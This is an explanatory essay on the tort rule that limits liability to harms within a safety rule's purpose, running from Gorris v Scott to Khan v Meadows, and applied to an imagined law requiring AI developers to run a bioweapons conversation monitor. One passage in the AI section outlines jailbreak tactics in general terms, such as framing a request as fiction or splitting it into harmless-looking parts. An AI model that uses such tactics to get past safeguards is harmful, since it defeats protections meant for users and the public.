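# Harms That Fall Outside the Purpose of the Safety Rule an AI Developer Violated

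## What does it mean for a harm to fall outside a safety rule's purpose?

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of private wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Legislatures and regulators often spell out what care requires in a given setting, such as guarding factory machines or driving under a speed limit. A safety rule is a requirement of this sort set down in a statute, regulation or binding standard. If someone breaks a safety rule and hurts somebody, courts usually count the breach against them. Under the protective-purpose limit, however, a breach supports liability only for the kind of harm that lawmakers wrote the rule to prevent, and only towards the people they wrote it to protect. Any other kind of harm falls outside the rule's purpose, even if obeying the rule would have prevented it. This limit matters to companies that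 develop AI models because lawmakers often write these companies' safety duties to address one kind of harm, such as weapons misuse or self-harm by minors, and the same model can hurt people in other ways.

The usual starting point is *Gorris v Scott*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in April 1874. Scott, a shipowner, had contracted to carry sheep to England from a foreign port. UK Parliament's *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869* let the Privy Council regulate the import of foreign animals to keep contagious diseases out of Great Britain and stop them spreading there. LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019) summarises one order under the Act as requiring pens of specific dimensions, with a specified floor, for sheep from foreign ports. Scott had not complied, and some of the sheep went overboard in a storm. Their owner sued for the loss on the ground that the pens were missing.

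The court decided the case on a demurrer, a procedure in which the defendant accepts the claimant's facts for the sake of argument but says they give no right to sue. The court therefore assumed that the missing pens had caused the loss, and still ruled against the owner.

Chief Baron Kelly, the senior judge, began with the reason for the pens, which was to prevent overcrowding because crowded animals fall ill more easily. He compared the order to a railway company's duty to keep the gates shut at a level crossing. Parliament imposed that duty to keep animals and vehicles off the line at the wrong times, so if a carriage drives through an open gate and a passenger is injured, the passenger can sue for the breach. Kelly would have allowed the sheep owner's claim if even one purpose of the 1869 Act had been to protect owners against the perils of the sea, but he found no such purpose, direct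 or indirect. Baron Pigott added that the case would have been different if the sheep had caught a disease for want of pens. He also pointed out that Parliament had given the Privy Council its powers to deal with disease, so the Council would have exceeded them if it had set out to stop animals going overboard.

The ruling covered only a claim based on the order, not any duty of care a carrier might owe a cargo's owner for other reasons.

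### Negligence and negligence per se

According to the law firm Wilson Elser, in many US states a person who sues for negligence must prove four elements: that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury. Conduct is a factual cause of a harm, or a but-for cause, if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the minimum test for causation, which Reynolds and Scales (2010) quote in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* from the leading American summary of tort law.

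On its own, the but-for test would make people liable for far too much. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of an open-access casebook, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a parked Porsche. The owner, a trauma surgeon, has to wait for a taxi, so an inexperienced intern treats her patient, who dies. But for the collision, the patient would have had better care, and his death also harms his widow. Courts need a further test to decide which of these harms the driver must pay for. They have traditionally called it proximate cause, though it has little to do with nearness in space or time.

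In a negligence case, a safety rule bears on breach, which is the defendant's failure to take reasonable care. A jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but under the US doctrine of negligence per se, a court takes the standard of care from a statute the defendant violated, on the theory that the legislature has already decided what care required. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of a free torts casebook, notes that courts usually extend the doctrine to local ordinances and administrative regulations. In some states an unexcused violation establishes breach, in others it creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut, and in others the jury may only weigh it as evidence.

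Because the doctrine takes a question away from the jury, judges check the fit between statute and accident before they apply it. The test in the CALI chapter has four parts. The law must aim to protect a class of people that includes the claimant, to protect the particular interest that suffered, to protect against the kind of harm that resulted, and to protect against the particular hazard that produced it. *Gorris* shows why the hazard is on the list. A drowned sheep and a sheep dead of disease are the same loss to the owner, and only the hazard differs. (How broadly a court should describe a harm is a matter of real dispute.)

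A claim can also depend on whether the injured person belongs to the class of people the rule protects. In *McCarthy v. Weathervane Seafoods* (2011), a self-employed heating and air-conditioning technician fell from a ladder while climbing to the roof of a restaurant in Nashua, New Hampshire. He alleged that the ladder was shorter than a state labor regulation allowed and that kitchen grease had made the ground under it slippery. The federal court ruled that the regulation did not apply to independent contractors serving private businesses, so the ladder's length could not establish negligence per se. His ordinary negligence claim about the grease survived because it did not depend on any statute.

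### The Restatement's three sections

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements that set out common-law rules in the form of a code. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. The Iowa Supreme Court, for example, adopted the Third Restatement's approach to the scope of liability in 2009. Three sections of the Third Restatement bear on harms outside a rule's purpose.

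Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) covers negligence per se. A person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that the violation caused and the victim belongs to the group it was designed to protect. The excuses in Section 15 include a reasonable attempt to comply, official wording so confusing that it led to the violation, and circumstances in which obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.

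Section 29 is broader because it applies to all careless conduct, whether or not a statute is involved. A person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was negligent because the child might shoot someone, and the broken toe has nothing to do with that danger. Lawyers call a harm that does match the danger a "harm within the risk." The protective-purpose limit applies the same idea to safety rules, and this rule-based version came first. In *Negligence in the Air*, Hurd and Moore (2002) trace the general test back to *Gorris* and the cases around it.

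Hurd and Moore, who reject the harm-within-the-risk test, state precisely what it commits its supporters to. A simple view treats negligence as a property of a person, N*x* ("*x* is negligent"). The test treats it as a three-place relation, N*xyz* ("*x* is negligent towards *y* with respect to *z*"), where *y* is a person and *z* is a type of harm. Under the test, the hunter is negligent towards the child with respect to gunshot wounds but not with respect to bruised or broken toes.

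The purpose test differs from foreseeability, though courts often conflate the two. Foreseeability usually depends on whether the defendant could have expected the harm, whatever the rule's purpose. Any shipowner in 1874 could have expected a storm to sweep loose animals off a deck, but that harm was still outside the purpose of an order meant to prevent disease.

Under section 30, which deals with coincidence, a person is not liable for a harm if the wrongful aspect of the conduct was of a type that does not generally increase the risk of that harm. The classic case is *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (Pennsylvania, 1899), in which a tree fell on a trolley car that was exceeding the local speed limit. The borough argued that at a lawful speed the car would not have been under the tree at that moment. This was true, but the argument failed because speed is as likely to carry a car clear of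 a falling tree as to bring it underneath. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in a passage reprinted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court similarly wrote that the requirement of proximate cause screens out consequences whose link to the conduct is "mere fortuity". Stapleton (2009), in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture*, lists sections 29 and 30 among the provisions that rest on the concept of risk, and considers that the drafters needed to clarify what "creating a risk" means. The two sections use the concept differently, since a court looks at why the conduct was wrong under section 29 and at how often such conduct leads to such harm under section 30.

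### Three questions about one breach

In everyday speech, "the breach caused the harm" can mean several things, and arguments about safety rules go wrong when people switch from one meaning to another. It helps to ask three separate questions about the sheep.

The but-for question is whether compliance would have prevented the harm in a single event. The judges in *Gorris* answered yes only because the demurrer required them to assume it. Hurd and Moore write more cautiously that penned sheep would "arguably" have stayed aboard. At a trial, Scott could have tried to show that the storm would have taken the pens and the sheep together.

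The condition of raised risk is that breaches of this sort make harms of this sort more likely in general. That is, P(harm | breach) must be greater than P(harm | compliance) across similar cases, with other circumstances alike. The sheep case very probably meets this condition. A pen with footholds in its floor holds an animal in place on a tilting deck, whatever the builder's reason for installing it, so over many voyages the ships without pens should lose more animals to the sea. Nobody measured this in 1874, but Baron Pollock, the third judge, was willing to suppose that the pens would be useful against the sea, and he still found for the shipowner.

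*Did lawmakers make the rule to prevent harms of this kind?* For the sheep the answer is no, and this alone decided the case.

Each question requires different evidence. A court settles the but-for question by reconstructing what happened on one voyage. Whether the missing pens raised the risk depends on how often sheep are lost with and without them, so records of many voyages would help, as would an experiment with pens and a tilting floor. A judge determines the rule's purpose by reading the preamble, the section that conferred the power to make the order, and the order itself. Even an experiment showing that pens save every sheep from every storm would not change the purpose of the 1869 Act, which was to control disease.

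The answers also vary independently. Suppose a driver speeds along an empty highway, slows to the limit on reaching a town, and hits a child who runs into the road there. If the driver had kept to the limit all the way, the car would have arrived some minutes later and missed the child. Speed limits exist partly to prevent collisions with pedestrians, but the earlier speeding affected only when the car reached the town, not how likely it was to hit someone there. The table compares this case with *Gorris* and two variations on it.

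| Case | Would compliance have prevented it? | Do such breaches raise the risk? | Is it the kind of harm the rule was for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm takes sheep from a ship without pens | Yes (assumed) | Very probably | No |
| Sheep catch a disease because the ship has no pens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheep die of a disease they already had on boarding | No | Yes | Yes |
| A driver who sped earlier hits a child at a lawful speed | Yes | No | Yes |

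Only the second row is a straightforward case for liability on the basis of the breach.

### A monitor in place of the pens

Safeguards on AI models raise the same questions. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. At this stage the model learns chemistry, medicine and whatever else the text covers, including dangerous material. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers to make it a helpful assistant. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Users can sometimes defeat refusal training with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, for instance by presenting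 the request as fiction or splitting it into parts that look harmless. Many developers therefore add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that reads the user's messages, the main model's replies or both, scores them for a defined kind of harmful content, and flags or blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harm from a model, whether training, filtering or monitoring.

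Suppose a law requires developers to run a conversation monitor to prevent their models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The monitor is a classifier that checks each reply before the user sees it, and the developer must withhold any reply it flags. One developer leaves the monitor off. A user with no interest in weapons asks the model how much of a medicine to take, receives a figure that is far too high, follows it and ends up in hospital. The monitor would have flagged that reply because it reacts to discussion of toxic doses.

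The case stipulates that compliance would have prevented this user's injury. It is less clear whether switching off such monitors makes injuries from bad dosing advice more common in general. A monitor tuned to weapons might catch most dangerous doses, or it might catch this one by luck and miss most others. A developer could find out by running the monitor on a large set of medical conversations that contain known errors. That test would not show whether lawmakers required the monitor to prevent injuries like this one, and on the facts given, they were concerned with biological weapons. The user is then in much the same position as the owner of the sheep, although in the United States a negligence claim that does not rest on the statute may still be available.

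## How do courts decide what a rule was for and which harms it covers?

Lawmakers seldom list the harms a safety rule is meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* the judges could rely on a statute devoted to animal disease, but most courts have less explicit evidence of purpose. They infer it from the rule's wording, from the title and history of the statute behind it, or from the precaution the rule requires. The outcome often depends on how they then word that purpose.

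### Evidence of purpose

Courts can infer a rule's unstated purpose from the precaution it requires. In the New York Court of Appeals' *DeHaen v. Rockwood Sprinkler Co. of Massachusetts* (1932), one contractor's workers had left a radiator ten or twelve inches from an open hoist shaft in an unfinished building. Another contractor's workers knocked it down the shaft, killing a man below. The general contractor, Turner Construction, had not fenced the shaft, although state labor law required a barrier on every side. On the two sides where workers loaded materials, the law allowed an adjustable barrier three to four feet above the floor and at least two feet back from the edge. Turner's liability depended on whether lawmakers meant the rule to keep objects from falling down the shaft or only people.

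Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the rule's main purpose was to stop workers from falling in. But a single bar on each side would have done that, and the legislature required something more solid on two of the sides. It had little reason to do so unless it also wanted to hold back loose material. The two-foot gap also suggested this second purpose, because a bar set back from the edge reminds workers not to store things there. The court upheld the judgment against Turner.

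Cardozo also made a weaker argument. He restated the protective-purpose limit but thought that where a statute lists no hazards, the accident itself can help show which ones the legislature had in mind. If courts relied on that alone, the limit would disappear, since any harm the safeguard would have prevented would be evidence that lawmakers meant to prevent it. The argument from the fence's design is better because it relies on a feature that the main purpose cannot explain, and because a lawyer could have made the argument before the radiator fell.

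Sometimes the evidence points to a single narrow purpose. In November 1952 a tug was towing a scow, a flat-bottomed barge, on the Schuylkill River in Philadelphia. The scow carried an open-flame kerosene lamp no more than three feet above the water, but a Coast Guard regulation required a height of at least eight feet. The flame ignited vapor from petroleum on the river's surface, and the fire killed a seaman on the tug. The trial judge found that a lamp at the lawful height would not have ignited the vapor, but he rejected the claim because the regulation existed only to prevent collisions.

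The context supports his reading. The regulation also covered how far away and from which directions other crews could see the light, and Congress had passed the parent Act in 1897 partly to align American rules with international rules on collisions at sea. But the Act required the Coast Guard to prescribe whatever lights it considered "necessary for safety", and safety includes protection from fire.

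In *Kernan v. American Dredging Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a seaman's family can recover from his employer even if the violated safety rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The Jones Act gives seamen the same right to sue that the earlier Federal Employers' Liability Act gives railroad workers, and the court had long allowed such claims in railroad cases. For example, it had allowed a claim by a locomotive fireman who blamed his lung disease on dust from faulty sanders, even though regulators required sanders for wheel traction. Justice William Brennan reasoned that Congress wanted injured workers to recover generously. In his view, the common law had developed its finer limits for people who were more nearly equal in means and ability to avoid danger.

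Justice John Harlan, dissenting, thought the railroad decisions depended on a close link between the Federal Employers' Liability Act and two statutes that Congress had passed to protect railroad workers. He saw no such link between the Jones Act and a rule about navigation lights. Under both opinions, a court has to consider the purpose of the safety rule and the law that gives the claimant a right to sue, and in *Kernan* that law outweighed the rule's purpose.

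### Duties without a specific rule

Courts face the same question when no rule prescribes a precaution and they must decide which danger called for one. In August 1997 Kevin Darby, a competent swimmer, drowned in a murky pond at Hardwick Hall, a country house owned by the National Trust, a conservation charity. Visitors often swam there, and the pond had no warning notice. Wardens sometimes told swimmers about Weil's disease, an occasionally fatal infection from rats' urine. Darby's widow won £114,194 at trial under a statute that requires occupiers to take reasonable care for their visitors' safety.

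On appeal in *Darby v National Trust* (2001), the widow's leading counsel came close to conceding that the risk of drowning made a weak case by itself. He argued that the risk of Weil's disease called for a warning notice, which would also have kept Darby out of the pond. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Justice May held that a duty to warn of Weil's disease could not support a claim for drowning, because the risks were "of an intrinsically different kind". He also held that the Trust had no duty to warn adults about drowning, since the danger was obvious. The court needed both rulings to defeat the claim, because the widow had relied on the disease to get around the obviousness of the drowning risk.

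In ordinary negligence cases, judges usually limit liability to the kinds of harm the defendant should have foreseen. The modern approach comes from *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, an Australian appeal that the Privy Council decided in 1961. A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. An English precedent from 1921 made careless people liable for all the direct consequences of their acts, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected that precedent, and the claim for the fire failed. Viscount Simonds reasoned that liability is always for some particular damage, so a court cannot declare someone liable before asking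 what the damage is.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords described the harm more broadly. Workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and a friend went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned the boy. The Scottish courts had rejected his claim because the workers could not have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the precise way it happened did not matter.

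Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Factory workers let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a cauldron of molten chemicals, but it did not splash anyone. A minute or two later, the heat set off a reaction in the cover that nobody at the time knew was possible, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The court held that the workers should have foreseen burns from a splash, but it would not treat the eruption as a kind of splash.

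*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. Both claimants were burned by an obvious source of heat in a way nobody could have predicted. Perhaps the difference is that the lamp was dangerous throughout, whereas the danger of a splash had passed before the eruption began. But if the judges in *Doughty* had described the harm as "burns from molten liquid", just as the *Hughes* judges spoke of burns from a lamp, the claimant would have won.

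### *Khan v Meadows*

In 2006 Omodele Meadows learned that her newborn nephew had haemophilia, a hereditary disease that prevents blood from clotting properly. She wanted to avoid having a child with the disease, so she asked her general practice whether she carried the gene. The practice arranged blood tests that could show only whether she had haemophilia herself. Dr Hafshah Khan told her the results were normal and failed to refer her for the genetic test she needed. In 2010 Meadows became pregnant with a son, who has severe haemophilia. Five years later doctors found that he also has autism, which the haemophilia did not cause or make more likely. With proper advice Meadows would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy.

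In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), Khan admitted negligence and accepted liability for the extra costs of raising a child with haemophilia, which the parties put at £1.4 million. The child also had autism, and the costs of both conditions came to £9 million, so £7.6 million depended on whether Khan was liable for the autism too. The High Court awarded the full £9 million, the Court of Appeal reduced it to £1.4 million, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the lower figure. Neither but-for causation nor foreseeability can explain the result, because both sides agreed that Meadows would not have had this child but for the bad advice and that autism is a foreseeable risk of any pregnancy.

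Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, with whom three other justices agreed, proposed six questions for analysing a negligence claim and answered them in this case as follows.

1. *Is the harm of a kind for which people can sue in negligence?* Yes. The law allows claims for the costs of caring for a disabled child.
2. *Which risks did the defendant have a duty to guard against?* Only the risk of a child with haemophilia, because that was what Meadows had asked about.
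3. *Did the defendant breach that duty?* Yes, as Khan admitted.
4. *Did the loss result from what the defendant did or failed to do?* Yes, for both conditions.
5. *Is each part of the loss closely enough connected to the subject of the duty?* The haemophilia costs are, and the autism costs are not.
6. *Does anything else prevent recovery, such as remoteness, another effective cause or the claimant's failure to limit the loss?* No.

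The purpose of the advice matters at the second and fifth questions. If the whole loss falls outside the duty, the claim fails at the second question. The judges give the example of an investor who buys shares in reliance on an audit meant to help current shareholders exercise their rights. The fifth question is for cases like this one, where one mistake leads to some losses inside the duty and others outside it.

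The court also separated the two sets of costs with a test from a 1990s House of Lords decision about careless property valuations. Under the but-for test, the court supposes that Khan had given correct advice. Meadows would then have ended the pregnancy and had neither set of costs. Under the valuation test, the court supposes instead that the advice Khan gave was true. If Meadows had not carried the gene, her son would still have had autism but not haemophilia. Only the haemophilia costs therefore result from the fact that made the advice wrong.

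Meadows relied on two earlier cases in which mothers had recovered the costs of disabilities unrelated to a doctor's mistake. Those mothers had wanted no more children at all, so the doctors' task was to prevent any birth, which made them responsible for the costs of any disability. The trial judge thought it unfair to treat a woman who would have ended one particular pregnancy differently from a woman who would have ended any pregnancy. The judge's view has some force, because Meadows sought advice to avoid having a child with haemophilia, and her son was born with it. But the Supreme Court focused on why the birth was unwelcome, which was the haemophilia, and held Khan responsible only for the costs of that condition.

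The other two justices reached the same result but disliked the six questions. Lord Burrows thought the inquiry into purpose rested on a policy of allocating risk fairly between doctor and patient, while Lord Hodge and Lord Sales considered the principle settled enough to apply without asking about fairness each time. Lord Burrows also argued that if Meadows could recover for autism here, she could hardly be denied recovery for a child with autism alone. This seems mistaken on the facts, because testing would have shown that such a child did not have haemophilia, Meadows would have continued the pregnancy, and her claim would have failed the but-for test. Lord Leggatt asked only whether the loss was causally connected to the subject of the advice. He pointed out that the court had heard no argument about careless driving or surgery, and he thought it unwise to redesign all of negligence law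 in a case about professional advice.

### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

The justices in *Khan* had an easier task because Meadows's counsel accepted the Court of Appeal's statement of what the consultation was for. Where the parties disagree about the purpose, a lawyer can often include or exclude a harm by describing the purpose differently. The wordings below are illustrations and do not come from the judgments.

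| Case | Wording that excludes the harm | Wording that includes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeHaen* | Workers falling down a shaft | Injuries from anything falling down a shaft | Included |
| *Kernan* | Collisions between vessels | Dangers from badly placed lamps | Excluded, but the limit did not apply |
| *Darby* | Infection from pond water | Dangers of swimming in the pond | Excluded |
| *The Wagon Mound* | Fouling by oil | Damage to property from spilled oil | Excluded |
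| *Hughes* | Burns from touching a lamp | Burns from a lamp | Included |
| *Doughty* | Burns from a splash | Burns from molten liquid | Excluded |
| *Khan* | Costs of haemophilia | Costs of a birth that good advice would have prevented | Autism costs excluded |

A court can define a rule's purpose too broadly or too narrowly. If it defined the purpose only as "safety," it would never exclude a harm as outside that purpose, because every safety rule shares it. No legislator in New York was thinking of a radiator thirty-eight inches high, and a court that required that much detail would reject nearly every claim.

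Evidence can narrow the choice between the extremes. A feature of the precaution may make no sense on the narrower reading, as Cardozo found with the fence in *DeHaen*. The rule-maker may have had power to deal with only one danger, as in *Gorris*, or a patient may have asked about only one disease. The test from the valuation cases can also be adapted to safety rules. The court asks whether the claimant would still have suffered the loss if the danger the rule was certainly aimed at had not existed. If so, the test places the loss outside the rule's purpose. Darby, for example, would have drowned even in a pond free of Weil's disease. But the court must identify the dangers the rule was aimed at before it can apply the test. In *DeHaen*, the radiator would have killed the man below even if nobody could have fallen down the shaft, so the test gives the wrong answer unless the court has already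 found that the rule was also meant to protect people from falling objects.

None of this evidence settles how broadly to describe a rule's purpose, so courts can choose the description that leads to the result they prefer. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) discusses local laws that require landowners to clear snow from the sidewalk. The Ohio Supreme Court decided in 1986 that these laws exist to help the city with its own work rather than to protect pedestrians from falls, so ignoring one does not make a landowner liable to a pedestrian who slips. Other courts stretch a law's purpose to help claimants. In 1933 the legal scholar Clarence Morris complained that judges credited legislatures with intentions the legislatures had probably never had.

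A court would face a similar choice with the imagined law that requires a monitor to detect help with biological weapons. It could describe the law's purpose as preventing attacks with such weapons or as keeping dangerous biological information from users. Only the second, broader purpose could cover the user who took the overdose. Cardozo's method would help the court choose if the law also required the monitor to flag ordinary doses of medicine, because a concern with weapons would hardly explain that requirement.

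### Following the policy decision

Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that American courts have been wrong to look for what legislatures intended about private negligence claims. Legislatures often pass safety statutes without considering how they should affect those claims, so there may be no such intention. The legislature has, however, decided that a certain precaution is worth taking. Under negligence per se, he argues, courts choose to adopt that decision out of respect for the legislature and because it is better placed than a jury to make it. Yowell (1997), in *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards*, likewise stresses that courts have a choice. He points out that under the Second Restatement a court "may" adopt a statutory standard that fits the accident, and could refuse an obsolete one, such as a six-mile-an-hour speed limit.

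According to Geistfeld, how much a rule's purpose matters depends on whether the defendant already owed the victim a duty of care. Courts sometimes rely on a statute to create a new duty. For example, after legislatures prohibited serving obviously drunk people, many American courts made taverns liable for crashes caused by drunk customers. Because such a duty comes from the statute, the protective-purpose limit applies, and the duty covers only the risks the statute addresses.

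Geistfeld would drop the limit if the duty already existed. Let B be the burden of a precaution and PL the expected harm it would avert (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size). In simplified form, a precaution is reasonable if B ≤ PL. By requiring the precaution, the legislature has decided that the risks it considered, PL₁, justify the burden. The ordinary duty of care also covers other foreseeable risks, PL₂. If B ≤ PL₁, then B ≤ PL₁ + PL₂, so anyone who omits the precaution has been careless with respect to both sets of risks.

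According to Geistfeld, this reasoning explains decisions that otherwise look like mistakes. In *Harned v. Dura Corp.* (Alaska, 1983), a portable air tank exploded and badly injured a man at work. The tank did not meet an engineering code that state law applied to places of public assembly, and the manufacturer argued that the man's workplace was not one. The court let him rely on the violation anyway, because the manufacturer had the same duty to build the tank properly wherever it was used.

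Arithmetic showing that the defendant should have taken the precaution does not by itself show that the defendant should pay for every harm the precaution would have averted, since section 29 of the Third Restatement ties liability to the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Geistfeld would include all the foreseeable risks within the existing duty. Under his approach, judges do not have to guess what legislators intended, but they still have to describe the risks that the existing duty covers, and *Hughes* and *Doughty* show how much can depend on that description. His approach would probably have led to the same result in *Darby*, because the Trust had no duty to warn adults of an obvious danger. For a developer that leaves a weapons monitor off, the outcome would depend on whether it already owed its users reasonable care in what the model tells them about medicines. If it did, a user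 who took an overdose could rely on the developer's failure to run the monitor, even though lawmakers had only weapons in mind.

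## Should liability stop at the rule's purpose?

Geistfeld would drop the protective-purpose limit only where the defendant already owed a duty of care. Other scholars disagree about whether courts should limit liability in this way at all. They usually discuss safety rules and ordinary carelessness together, because the harm-within-the-risk test raises the same issue even when nobody has broken a rule.

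### Reasons for the limit

The main argument for the limit is that liability should match blame. A careless person is to blame for taking a particular risk, so that risk should determine which harms they must pay for. According to Hurd and Moore, an English judge suggested as early as 1850 that liability should extend no further than the risks that gave rise to it. Judge Learned Hand put the point more strongly in a 1932 American case quoted in *The Gun and the Paperweight* (Fennell 2022). As long as liability depends on disregard for the victim's interests, Hand wrote, it is "an anomaly, and indeed vindictive" to make defendants pay people whose interests they did not disregard.

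Courts already require fault to match the harm in cases of deliberate wrongs. If a man throws a rock at someone, misses and breaks a shop window, courts do not treat his intention to hit a person as an intention to damage property. Supporters of the limit think courts should treat carelessness the same way. Hurd and Moore reply that matching in the rock case serves to separate intentional wrongs from reckless and negligent ones, which carry lighter penalties. The man may still be liable for breaking the window carelessly. But negligence is the lowest grade of fault, so a careless person whose fault does not match the harm pays nothing. This difference weakens the analogy with intention, although it does not answer Hand, who thought the victim must be someone the defendant had wronged.

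Supporters also say that liability should not depend on coincidence, such as the tree falling on the speeding trolley in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*. This is a good reason to require that the violation raised the risk of the harm, which courts can do without asking what the rule was for. It does not support the result in *Gorris v Scott*, because a ship without pens probably loses more sheep to storms.

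The remaining argument is about proportion. Hurd and Moore imagine a driver whose trip creates many remote risks, including the risk that a seagull will bounce off the car's roof and hit an old lady. Suppose these risks together slightly outweigh the trip's benefits. It seems excessive to make the driver pay for the woman's injury because of all the other things that might have gone wrong. Hurd and Moore would still hold the driver liable, as long as a reasonable person could have known of the risk beforehand.

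Many people will find that result too harsh, but the limit is a crude way to keep liability in proportion because it depends on the kind of harm, not its size. In *Koehler v. Waukesha Milk Co.* (1926), a milk vendor left a chipped bottle on a customer's doorstep. She cut her hand, developed blood poisoning because of a rare blood condition, and died. The vendor was liable for her death. A hunter who hands a child a loaded gun owes nothing if the child drops it and breaks a toe, even though a broken toe is a far smaller loss than the gunshot wound the hunter carelessly risked.

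### Hurd and Moore's objections

Hurd and Moore first object that negligence depends on all the risks of an act taken together. They discuss a 1947 case in which Judge Hand asked whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. That accident was unlikely, and the risk of it alone would hardly have justified paying an attendant. But an attendant could also have noticed a fire or kept vandals away from the cargo. If the owner was careless because of all these risks combined, there is no single risk to compare with the harm that happened.

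A defender of the limit could try to count only the risks that matter most, but two tests for picking them out fail. Counting a risk only if it would justify the precaution by itself leaves out ordinary cases of carelessness. Hurd and Moore describe a mother driving at sixty-five miles an hour who keeps looking away from the road to find a cassette for the children in the back. The added danger to the children is small, and so is the danger to other drivers, hitchhikers and animals on the road, but together these dangers make her careless. Counting a risk only if the act would have been reasonable without it fails when an act creates two dangers and either would be enough to make it careless. The act would still be careless if one danger were removed, so neither counts, and the person who created both would escape liability.

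A more careful version counts a risk if it is a necessary part of some group of risks that together justify the precaution. Hurd and Moore test this version with two people who create the same total risk. To put numbers on their example, suppose each person could remove all the risks with a precaution that costs 5.5.

| | Large risk | Small risks | Total risk | Can a small risk tip the balance? |
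|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | Fifteen risks of 1 each | 20 | Yes, since 5 + 1 is more than 5.5 |
| Second person | 15 | Five risks of 1 each | 20 | No, since 15 is enough alone and the five small risks add up to only 5 |

If one of the small risks leads to an injury, this version holds the first person liable but not the second, although both were equally careless. The second person escapes liability only because one of the other risks was so large. Hurd and Moore conclude that every risk has to count, and the test then excludes nothing.

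The objection is strong against section 29 of the Third Restatement, which applies to carelessness in general, but weaker against a limit based on a safety rule, because lawmakers may have recorded which dangers they meant to prevent. In *Gorris*, the preamble to the 1869 Act named disease, so the judges did not need to sort through every risk of carrying loose sheep. Hurd and Moore accept that such a clear record would solve the problem, but doubt that legislatures often leave one. Legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons, or for no particular reason, and a court that speaks of their shared purpose may be choosing the purpose it thinks best.

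Hurd and Moore also argue that courts draw the wrong conclusion even when the record clearly shows which risks a legislature considered. Courts rely on a safety statute, they say, because the legislature has studied whether a precaution is worthwhile. Parliament had studied disease, so the 1869 Act was good evidence that pens were worthwhile against disease, but it told courts nothing about drowning. Deciding negligence, however, requires weighing all the risks. If the legislature considered only some of them, a jury should be free to give the breach little weight. If those risks alone were enough to make the pens worthwhile, the shipowner was careless whichever risk led to the loss. In either case, Hurd and Moore see no reason to ask whether Parliament had that kind of loss in mind.

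This shows that the shipowner should have installed pens. Whether he should pay for drowned sheep depends on Hurd and Moore's second objection, that the limit lets blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they caused. In their example, an owner lets a dangerous dog run loose, and it bites nobody but buries a neighbor's Ming vase. The owner may never have thought about vases, but already had a good reason to leash the dog, and the leash would have saved the vase without any further precaution.

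A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). Floating ice knocked a badly moored ship loose. The ship struck another, and the two jammed against a drawbridge, causing flooding for miles. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that the extra danger of unlikely but greater damage "should inculpate him further rather than limit his liability". But he meant only damage that resembled the expected kind, arose from the same forces and fell on the same group of people. A storm and an infectious disease are different forces, so *Kinsman* gives Hurd and Moore less support than they suggest.

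Blame alone cannot justify liability. A driver who speeds and hits nobody may deserve a fine but owes no damages, and the trolley crew in *Berry* were at fault for speeding but not responsible for the tree. Hurd and Moore's better argument is about who should bear a loss that has already happened. It seems fairer to place the loss on a shipowner whose breach made it more likely than on an innocent owner of sheep. Supporters of the limit have to explain why the purpose of the pens should reverse that judgment. Hand's answer is that the shipowner did not wrong the sheep's owner with respect to storms, which is hard to accept if the danger was obvious and the pens would have cost nothing extra.

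The third objection is that the harm-within-the-risk test misdescribes decided cases. Hurd and Moore show that it cannot replace every other test of proximate cause, as some scholars wanted. If a railroad carelessly spills gasoline in a town and an arsonist sets it alight, fire is exactly the danger that made the spill careless, yet courts have held that the arsonist's deliberate act relieves the railroad of responsibility. In the milk bottle case, the vendor had to pay for a death that nobody would have expected from a chipped bottle. These cases count against using the test alone, but not against the protective-purpose limit, because Hurd and Moore acknowledge that courts do apply the test when a claim rests on a statute.

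### Porat's railings

In *Expanding Liability for Negligence Per Se*, Porat (2009) argues that the limit can defeat the rule's purpose. He adapts an example from the Third Restatement in which a statute requires employers to put railings on their stairs if they have at least five disabled employees. One employer violates the statute, and an able-bodied employee falls. A railing would have prevented the fall, but under the usual approach the employee cannot rely on the breach because the statute exists to protect disabled people.

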